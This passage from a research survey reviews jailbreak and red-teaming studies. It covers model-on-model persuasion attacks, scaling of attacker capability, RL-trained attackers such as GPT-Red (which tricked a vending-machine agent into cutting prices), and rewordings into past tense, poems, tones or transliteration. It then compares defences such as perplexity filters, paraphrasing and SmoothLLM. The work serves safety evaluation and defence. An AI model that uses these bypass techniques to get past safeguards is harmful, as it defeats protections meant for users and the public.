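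In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5-397B try to get persuasive essays from each other and from copies of themselves. The essays were meant to contradict a scientific or historical consensus on six topics, ranging from creationism to Holocaust denial. Each attacker had ten five-turn conversations per topic with each target, and the researchers measured how often it asked for the essay in its first message. Grok always did. Opus did 97% of the time overall and 83% of the time on Holocaust denial. Qwen never did on Holocaust denial, and did in only 13 of 30 conversations on race and intelligence.

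Success rates alone don't show whether the attacker refused to make a request. Qwen's attacks on Opus produced no essays denying the Holocaust because Qwen had refused to ask for one, so this result doesn't show that Opus has a strong safeguard. Grok's attacks are better evidence about the targets' safeguards because Grok asked every time and got no such essay from any of the three targets. Although Grok was willing to make these requests, it was the weakest attacker overall, with an average success rate of 12%, compared with 34% for Qwen and 41% for Opus.

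These attackers received less guidance than Hagendorff and colleagues' did, and Opus, as an attacker, came up with arguments that its instructions hadn't mentioned. But some of the successes weren't really jailbreaks. As a target, Opus wrote the essay in its first reply in 17% of conversations, before the attacker had applied any pressure. The judge also counted as successes essays that Opus had labelled as one-sided and essays in the voice of a fictional character.

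### Whether stronger models make stronger attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used further training to remove the refusals from 22 open models so that they could test ability separately from willingness. They then ran more than 600 pairings of attacker and target on 50 requests, using PAIR, TAP and two other methods. An attack counted as successful if at least one of up to 25 attempts worked, and they kept the result of the best method for each pairing. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

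Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often. Panfilov and colleagues give the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another, which is strong either way. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to jailbreak. The result for a pairing depended mainly on the gap between the two models, which they calculated with the logit function:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

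The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The researchers fitted a separate line for each target, and the median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the two models have equal exam scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. If they swap roles, the prediction falls to about 8%. A curve fitted to one family of open models also gave good predictions for newer closed models from Google and OpenAI.

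This implies that a developer's safeguards can weaken without any change to the model, because somebody releases a better open model that can attack it. It also implies that human testers will become less effective as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues make this forecast by treating a human tester as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, which is crude. As they acknowledge, human testers can carry a discovery from one request to the next, and the four methods don't cover everything a person might try.

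It is also uncertain whether the stronger targets resist attacks because they are more capable. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had better safety training, so exam scores may partly reflect that training. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this was because the Llama 2 models refused too readily and Llama 3 8B had been trained on adversarial prompts. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

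Nogueira and colleagues' later tests support the same conclusion. Opus, as the attacker, had an average success rate of 40% against Qwen3.5-397B and 48% against Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same generation about a hundredth of the size. Its average was 95% against Qwen2.5-7B, from the previous generation. Better safety training in the newer generation is a better explanation for these results than general ability. If general ability were the main protection, Qwen3.5-4B should have been much easier to persuade than Qwen3.5-397B.

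The results for attackers are harder to reconcile. Against Qwen3.5-397B, the old Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 10% of the time. Three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters, all succeeded 27% or 28% of the time, and Opus reached 40%. Size made no difference among the Qwen3.5 models, and refusals by the attackers don't explain this. On the three topics where these attackers were nearly always willing to ask, the three Qwen3.5 models' rates were 53%, 53% and 57%, compared with 20% for the old model and 77% for Opus. Each of these rates comes from just 30 conversations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of size. Arguing for an essay may also be easy enough that a small model from 2026 does it about as well as a large one. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers included models from as far back as 2023 and as small as one billion parameters, so differences in ability were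 more likely to matter.

In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, an attacking model's success was more closely correlated with its exam scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than with its scores in science and engineering. They speculate that models that attack well draw on an understanding of people and persuasion. The evidence is only a correlation, and models that do well in one subject generally do well in the others.

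### Attackers trained for the job

Panfilov and colleagues point out that their formula could fail for a weak model trained specifically to attack, because its exam scores would understate how well it could attack. They thought this danger was limited in 2025, because attackers trained on one target often did poorly against newer targets.

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for whatever works, so the attacker settles on a few successful prompts and stops exploring, as Perez and colleagues found with the word "invisible". It also rewards the attacker for fooling the judge, so the attacker may learn to write prompts that draw harmless replies the judge scores as toxic. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the judge gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a polite reply about whether cats can be friends with humans.

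Researchers usually keep an attacking model from repeating itself by rewarding variety as well as success. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that earlier attackers were generally varied or effective, but rarely both. They used a language model to generate many different goals, then trained an attacker to pursue each goal with prompts unlike its previous ones. They report that the resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and still worked well.

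*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) tested a similar reward on a small open model that was attacking a copy of itself. The reward slightly lowered the attacker's success rate on the kinds of goal it had trained on but raised it on unfamiliar ones, a worthwhile trade-off for a developer looking for unknown weaknesses. Training collapsed under some settings, and the researchers could not explain why.

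Another remedy for the loss of variety is to train the target to resist each attack, so that the attacker has to find new ones. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that an attacker facing an improving target kept its attacks varied for longer, but by the 24th round of training they were no more varied than those of an attacker whose target had stayed the same.

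OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to overcome the problem (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and gave it about as much reinforcement learning as a recent production model receives, mainly on prompt injection but also on some jailbreaks. In each exercise, the attacker has a goal and one place to put its text, such as an email that the defending model will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works and nothing if it breaks the rules of the exercise. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training updates both models.

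In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then had it face many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had apparently learned to look for each model's weaknesses. They also report that its attacks varied widely across repeated attempts at the same exercise, but they judged this by reading the attacks, and a measurement would be more convincing.

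The training improved the attacker. On ten data-theft exercises that GPT-Red had not trained on, GPT-5.5 without this training matched it on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress. Since GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, most of this difference must come from practice at attacking, which an exam score would not measure. Panfilov and colleagues had said their formula might miss cases like this.

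GPT-Red also found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than human competitors had in the same scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest. Part of its lead came from testing drafts on the target. As the attacker, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the competitors when it could not test drafts and did considerably better when it could. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4% against GPT-5.6, which had been trained on its attacks.

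In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, made by the company Andon Labs, sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too. It also cancelled another customer's order.

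### From experiments to real attackers

None of these experiments observed people who wanted to cause harm. Even in the vending machine experiment, which targeted a real system, the attacker was working for OpenAI. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate for a particular threat model, meaning an assumption about who is attacking, how and why. PAIR's rate for GPT-4 is an estimate for a program that has 90 attempts and a list that gives equal weight to ten kinds of misuse. Real users ask for some things far more often than others, and most of them probably give up sooner. Some are more skilled than PAIR, or combine a model's suggestions with their own ideas.

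Real attackers also face obstacles that most of these studies left out, namely the guard models and account monitoring that surround a model in a commercial product. Wallace and colleagues say that this omission inflates the success rates in their own evaluation. A provider might soon close an account that sent a target thousands of messages about poisons and explosives, as Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers did.

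A low success rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it covers only the attacks the researchers tried. PAIR never succeeded against Claude 2.1, but a better attacker or a person might. A high rate can also mislead, because the harmful answers may be wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some of them by hand, but could not confirm that all were accurate or that the instructions would work.

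Panfilov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the real-world harm from jailbroken models was "rather limited", if there was any. They expected the danger to grow as models gained the ability to act on their own. Experiments between models can measure how easily an attack could succeed, but researchers need records of actual misuse to learn how often people use such attacks and what they do with the answers.

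## Experiments that reword the same request

Attackers such as PAIR and TAP can change anything about a prompt, so when one succeeds it is hard to tell which change got past the target's safeguards. Rewording experiments are more controlled because researchers change only one feature of the wording, such as the tense. They take a list of requests that a model usually refuses, reword each one, and count how many the model no longer refuses. A language model normally does the rewording because the lists contain hundreds or thousands of requests.

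These experiments work best when the reworded request asks for exactly what the original did, because the more a rewording adds, the harder it is to attribute a safeguard's failure to the wording alone. Changing the tense adds very little, but a poem replaces most of the words, and a persuasive message adds a reason to answer.

### Past and future tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a very small change, putting each request in the past tense. In the cinema example, "How does the film end?" would become "How did the film end?" GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the requests, and GPT-4 judged whether each rewording worked. A request counted as a success if any of its rewordings did. The researchers then repeated the test with questions about the future. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that succeeded.

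| Target | Plain request | Past tense, up to 20 rewordings | Future tense, up to 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
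| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Rewording requests in the future tense is a useful control because it used the same rewording model, number of attempts and judge as the past tense. The past tense succeeded more often against every target, so repeated attempts can't explain the whole effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history, but their results don't show which explanation is right.

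The developers of the open model R2D2 had trained it to resist GCG's suffixes. That training gave it little protection against a change of tense, though it was also the weakest model on plain requests. GPT-4o is a clearer example of a model that resists GCG suffixes but not past-tense questions. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of the requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o.

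For most target models, rewording requests in the past tense worked on nearly all of those about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests of the latter kinds contain more words that mark them as harmful. The method also worked less well on requests for a particular piece of writing, such as a poem glorifying an event, because the past tense can turn a request for a poem into a question about how people wrote such poems. The o1 models sometimes gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself, and GPT-4 could still count this as a jailbreak.

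Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests with refusals, mixed these with ordinary conversations, and tested the model on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the share of 100 harmless requests on similar topics that the model refused rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals in the training data, the attack's success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests, a figure that rose to 61% with 30% refusals.

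The trained model refused past-tense requests it had never seen, so it had already been able to recognise them and had lacked only the right examples. But the test rewordings came from the same method as the training examples. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the model would resist other kinds of rewording, and a developer can't train on every kind in advance.

The weakness also appears in a model newer than those in the table. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) tested a past-tense attack on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, using a standard list of 100 requests. The attack's success rate was 57.9%, compared with 3.5% for the plain requests.

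### Tone

*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rewrite harmful requests from three public lists in eleven tones, including polite, fearful, flattering and angry, and tested the rewrites on 16 models. The largest increase in the attack success rate was 57 percentage points, for a small Llama model on a list of 200 requests.

That figure appears to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the plain wording succeeded on about 10% of requests on the same list, and at least one tone succeeded on about 36%. The best single tone, curiosity, averaged only 14%, and the angry, scolding and threatening ones were all below 5%, so much of the increase probably came from trying eleven different wordings. Sending the plain request eleven times would not have had the same effect, because Panda and Rai had turned off the randomness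 in the models' answers.

A change of tone could also cause a refusal. Fearful rewordings succeeded on 13.2% of requests, and the plain wording had failed on most of these (9.7% of all requests). Both wordings succeeded on only 3.5%, about a third of the requests on which the plain wording had worked. This suggests that many of these requests were close to the border between refusal and compliance, where a small change could tip the model either way.

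To check whether tone mattered, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite the emotional prompts in a neutral tone. The average success rate on that list fell from 36% to 11%, about the same as for the plain requests. They conclude that tone, not rewording in general, caused the increase. This is good evidence only if the neutral versions had as many chances to succeed as the emotional ones.

### Poems

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies with 20 handwritten poems, in English and Italian, that put dangerous requests into metaphor. With one attempt per poem, the models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time.

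Their second, much larger test used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1 turned the prompts into poems, and each model answered both versions of every prompt once. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the prose prompts to 43.07% for the poems.

The increase varied widely between companies. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on poems than on prose. The jailbreak is therefore less universal than the paper's title suggests.

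Three open models judged the answers by majority vote. All three were also targets, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. The judges were told to count willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, which is a looser standard than requiring usable help. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the judges and five people who labelled 600 of the answers. They discarded the less than 1% of poems that no longer belonged to the original category of harm, but a poem can stay in the same category and still ask for something different.

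Queiroz (2025) objects in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* that the researchers withheld the poems for security reasons and measured no features of verse, such as metre or rhyme. Without such measurements, it is unclear whether the effect comes from poetry itself or from any sufficiently unusual language.

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution about the handwritten poems. It used 20 pairs of poems and prose requests covering the same four areas of risk. The open model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a success rate for poems means little without a rate for the same requests in prose. The difference was clear for the 1,200 machine-made poems, with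 unsafe answers to 46.9% of the poems and 10.4% of the prose prompts.

### Where rewording stops being paraphrase

The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* extends the poetry experiment to other literary and scholarly forms. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) again started with AILuminate prompts and had a DeepSeek model rewrite them in five ways. Each method hid the request inside a text and gave the target model an interpretation task. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the original prompts to 55.75% for the whole benchmark. The paper also reports a rate of 55.14% for the rewritten prompts alone. Success rates for the five methods ranged from 36.83% to 64.68%.

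Every company's models gave unsafe answers more often than they did to plain requests, but the rates again differed by company. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to 16.73% of the rewritten prompts, OpenAI's to about 42%, and several other companies' to more than 65%. In the study that used poems, OpenAI's rate was only 8.7%. The two studies tested different sets of models, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that models that resist harmful requests written as poems may not resist other kinds of rewording.

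Galisai and colleagues describe their results as a failure of "stylistic robustness", meaning that refusals depend too much on style. But the rewritten prompts also give the target a new task. In a comparable case, a user who wants to know how a film ends might give the assistant an invented essay and ask for an interpretation, hoping that it will reveal the ending. Trying to complete the new task may make the target less likely to refuse, whatever the style. The benchmark can't separate the two effects because it has no version with the same style but without the extra task.

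Seven of the benchmark's eight authors also worked on the poetry study, and no outside group appears to have directly replicated either. The closest independent evidence comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which applied published jailbreak methods to 264 AILuminate prompts and tested eight open models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a much smaller increase than in the other two studies.

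Maple and colleagues keep their methods secret, so their tests may not include poetry at all, and their figure averages eleven methods of very different strength. Their result is therefore not a failed replication. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request inside a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. Methods that only encoded or slightly altered the text had success rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. Changing the apparent purpose of a request thus seems to work better than changing its surface form, which fits the idea that the added task matters in the humanities benchmark.

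Averages can also hide an effective method. Three of the five large models, including a version of Gemma 4, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Yet *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* reports that rewording requests in the past tense worked more than half the time on Gemma 4. Maple and colleagues warn that a low rate of unsafe answers may mean that the model recognised the attack, but also that it couldn't follow the altered prompt or that the judge misread its answer.

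Compared with human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, a perfectly safe model would have scored 37.9% on the benchmark, about twice the average reported under attack. The judge must therefore have flagged safe answers less often in the main test, but it is unclear how much less often. Maple and colleagues also could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers. They give several likely reasons, including those papers' looser definitions of success and older, weaker targets.

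### Reasons to answer

Persuasive prompts go further than paraphrase by adding an argument for answering. The best-known collection is from a 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), the study identified forty techniques and grouped them into thirteen strategies. Such prompts include appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, in which a model without refusal training rewrites each request several times, using a single principle of persuasion each time. This lets researchers compare the principles on the same request.

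An argument can change the right answer. Suppose the cinema's visitor says, "I'm reviewing the film for a newspaper and need to check the ending." If that is true, the cinema might want its assistant to answer. A safeguard that ignored everything except the underlying question would refuse many people with good reasons for asking. When persuasion works on a model, the mistake may be that the model relied on a claim it couldn't check. This failure differs from answering a question in one tense and refusing it in another, and training on more wordings might not fix it.

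Methods that persuade people don't always get dangerous material from a model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a technique from social psychology in which a person makes an excessive request, expects a refusal, and follows it with a smaller one. A pilot with Claude Haiku 4.5 used two groups of 25 requests, with ten attempts at each. With this technique, compliance rose from 16.4% to 27.6% for requests whose answers had no practical use, and fell from 27.6% to 19.2% for requests whose answers someone could use. Neither change was statistically significant, so the pilot is only weak evidence that persuasion works better on requests whose answers have no practical use.

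When an attacker invents new arguments over several turns, as in Nogueira and colleagues' experiments, the result is a model-written attack with no fixed rewording to compare with the original request.

### Whether the model understood the request

A model might answer a reworded request because it understood the request and failed to refuse, or because it misunderstood what the user wanted. The difference matters for estimates of harm, since a model that misunderstood the request is unlikely to give useful help with it.

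For past-tense questions, the evidence favours a failure to refuse, since the questions are in plain English and many of the answers were specific. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also read the reasoning summaries that o1-preview showed users. In successful jailbreaks, the model acknowledged in these summaries that the request might be harmful, but often answered because the question was about history. This is an example of mismatched generalisation, the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training.

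Experiments with poems are harder to interpret, because metaphor can make a request unclear as well as disguise it. To investigate why poems get past Qwen3-14B's safeguards, Sorokoletova and colleagues removed poetic devices such as rhyme and alliteration one at a time from 30 poems, and added the same devices to the poems' 30 prose counterparts. No single device was decisive. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of the poems, and adding it led to unsafe answers for seven of the prose requests.

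In those seven cases, however, the model's behaviour changed because the researchers had replaced explicit words with less obvious ones to make the lines rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself. They then tested vocabulary directly and found that moving explicitly harmful terms between the prose and the poems consistently changed the model's behaviour, while swapping more neutral words did not. Qwen3-14B's refusals therefore seem to depend partly on particular words, which is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of why the past tense failed on some subjects.

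Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one. They condensed the weights for each prompt into 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether the answer would be unsafe with only 66% accuracy for poems and 67% for prose, where guessing would score about 50%. The researchers conclude that the model detects poetry but processes style largely separately from harm.

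The model's attention could differ between poems and prose without any recognition of poetry, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts and were punctuated differently. Punctuation was among the classifier's strongest clues. Attention predicted unsafe answers only weakly, but this is also inconclusive, because information about harm may be in other parts of the model. The experiment shows that a poem's form affects processing inside the model, but it does not test whether the model understood what the poem asked for.

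*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested understanding more directly, but by changing the script instead of paraphrasing. The study took 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, then wrote the Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters and replaced some of the English letters with digits (Leetspeak). These changes keep the words the same, so the two versions in each language certainly have the same meaning. Ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters answered all six versions of each request, giving 12,000 answers. The table shows the average results.

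| Form of the request | Refused | Off topic | On topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 64.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Hindi script | 92.5% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary English | 98.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| English in Leetspeak | 47.8% | 51.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

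The models usually responded to the altered requests by writing about something else, so a judge that looked only for refusals would have counted most of those requests as jailbreaks. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of the 12,000 answers (1.0%), and in at most 4.5% for any one model and altered script. Bin Safi cut the answers off after 96 tokens, which could have hidden some harmful detail, but the rate for altered requests was at most 4.0% in a smaller test that allowed 256 tokens.

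The off-topic answers look like a failure to understand. To check, Bin Safi showed each model an altered request alongside four similar requests in the original script and asked which one had the same meaning. The study read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. Each question appeared four times with the correct option in a different place, and a model had to choose correctly at least three times. The study counted results only for the 12 combinations of model and script in which the model could reliably answer questions in this format.

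When asked for the meaning, the models recovered it for 440 of the 600 requests in the 12 combinations. They refused only 18.0% of those 440, compared with 8.1% of the other 160. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning in 78.5% of trials with Arabic in Latin letters, but refused 5% of those requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

The models could work out what the requests meant, but apparently didn't when they were just answering. Bin Safi tested this by having five models convert each request into its original script and then respond to their own conversion. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. With Hindi, one Gemma model's refusals rose from 34% to 86% of 50 requests. The increase was generally larger where the model converted the text more accurately, which suggests that refusal training still worked once the meaning was in a form that triggered it.

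These findings probably don't carry over fully to paraphrase, because a model doesn't have to decode a fluent English question before answering it. Bin Safi's measurements of which internal features were most active for different versions of a request support this distinction. Overlap scores were 0.59 to 0.77 for paraphrases in the same script, compared with 0.21 to 0.54 between the original and altered scripts. A paraphrase therefore activates features more like the original's, and is more likely to get an on-topic answer.

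Off-topic answers may also become less common as models improve. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the ten models, had the highest rates of on-topic answers (14.0%) and of answers with specific harmful content (4.0%) when requests were in Arabic written in Latin letters. Bin Safi suggests that larger models may read altered text well enough to need refusal training that covers it. The poetry study found a similar pattern among OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The smallest gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the machine-made poems, the middle one to 3.7% and the largest to 6.1%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, in which case their low rates reflect poor reading as well as good safeguards.

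## The same defences against suffixes and against fluent text

The most direct way to test whether fluent attacks are harder to stop than suffixes is to try both against the same model with the same defence. Models often answer a reworded request that they would otherwise refuse, but that alone doesn't compare the two kinds of attack. Researchers have made the comparison mostly with three defences from 2023 that need little compute. One filters out improbable text, one paraphrases the prompt before the model reads it, and one makes random changes to the prompt and takes a vote. None of them checks whether the prompt asks for something harmful.

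### Perplexity filters

A language model can assign a probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. If the n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If every token has the same probability p, the perplexity is 1/p. If each token of "How does the film end?" has a probability of 0.1 and each token of a gibberish suffix has a probability of 0.0001, the question has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. A prompt with equal numbers of tokens from each has a perplexity of about 316, because the formula averages logarithms. A filter with a threshold of 100 would block this prompt but let through "What happens in the last scene?", which would score about 10, like any ordinary question.

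Fluent text around a suffix lowers the average. In this example, 20 suffix tokens after 80 fluent ones give a perplexity of only about 40. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately, so a stretch entirely within the suffix still scores 10,000. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90% of real GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

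In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter against GCG suffixes on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so a harmful request with no suffix always passed. The basic filter missed 1% of the suffix prompts on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter caught them all. When they changed GCG's search to favour more probable tokens, the suffixes soon worked no better than the plain request, so GCG could not easily avoid producing gibberish.

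The basic filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the probabilities. Jain and colleagues thought these rates were too high to block flagged prompts outright and suggested passing them to another defence. A developer who lowered the threshold to catch more fluent attacks would flag even more ordinary prompts, and the fluent attacks might still score lower than many of them.

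### Why paraphrasing removes a suffix

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Request with suffix | The same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

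Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. But this defence works only if the target refuses the request itself, and Alpaca answered almost every harmful request even without an attack. Alpaca's rate of answering fell slightly only because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

A suffix works through its exact tokens. Paraphrasing removes them because it preserves only a text's meaning, and gibberish has little or none. Jain and colleagues also found that a suffix could fail when they kept every character but divided the text into different tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". This cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, though it didn't help on Falcon. Vicuna also answered 11% of the plain requests after the change, up from 6%, so its refusals seem to depend partly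 on familiar tokens too.

A fluent attack works mainly through its meaning. If a visitor to the cinema's website wraps the question about the ending in a long invented story, a good paraphrase will keep both the story and the question. A paraphraser that removed such stories would also remove the context that honest users provide.

Paraphrasing also makes models worse at following ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, which tests this ability, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, which probably explains part of the loss.

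### Random changes and a vote

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) built a defence that relies on suffixes being easy to disrupt. GCG's suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, but randomly changing 10% of the characters in each suffix could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, often ten, and randomly changes some characters in each. It changes characters throughout the prompt because it has no information about where a suffix might be. The target answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbreaks. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise it returns one of the safe answers. An ordinary question is usually still readable after the changes, as in "How does the fi!m end?"

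Suppose that each altered copy has a probability r of getting a safe answer. With an even number N of copies, the probability that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer is

Σ C(N, t) × r^t × (1 − r)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and r = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. With r = 0.2, it is only 3.3%. The vote therefore amplifies whichever outcome is more common. This is an advantage against a suffix, which a few changed characters usually break. Against a fluent prompt that usually survives the changes, ten copies give less protection than one.

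The extra copies multiply the computation needed, although two are enough to stop most suffixes. With one kind of random change, two copies cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 14%. The changes also make ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that SmoothLLM cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5, an open model, from 61.6% to 31.3% on a test of following precise instructions.

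### PAIR and GCG under the same defences

Chao and colleagues tested the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM against GCG and against PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises fluent prompts. The table shows the percentage of 100 requests for which each attack succeeded. The GCG suffixes used on the two GPT models came from attacks on Vicuna.

| Target | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
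|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| Llama 2 | GCG | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | PAIR | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |

The comparison is clearest on Vicuna because both attacks worked well on it without a defence. The filter stopped 95% of GCG's successes but only 8% of PAIR's. SmoothLLM stopped 91% of GCG's and 56% of PAIR's. It therefore helped somewhat against fluent prompts, but PAIR still succeeded on 39 of the 100 requests. On Llama 2, both attacks failed so often without a defence that the results are weak evidence about the defences.

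In these static tests, the attackers prepared their prompts without regard to the defence. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, point out that such tests give only a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed by adapting. Their own static tests, with a different judge, produced a similar gap on Vicuna. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4% but PAIR's only from 69% to 55%, and the perplexity filter blocked none of PAIR's successful prompts. This confirmation is only partly independent, since several of the same researchers worked on PAIR, SmoothLLM and *JailbreakBench*.

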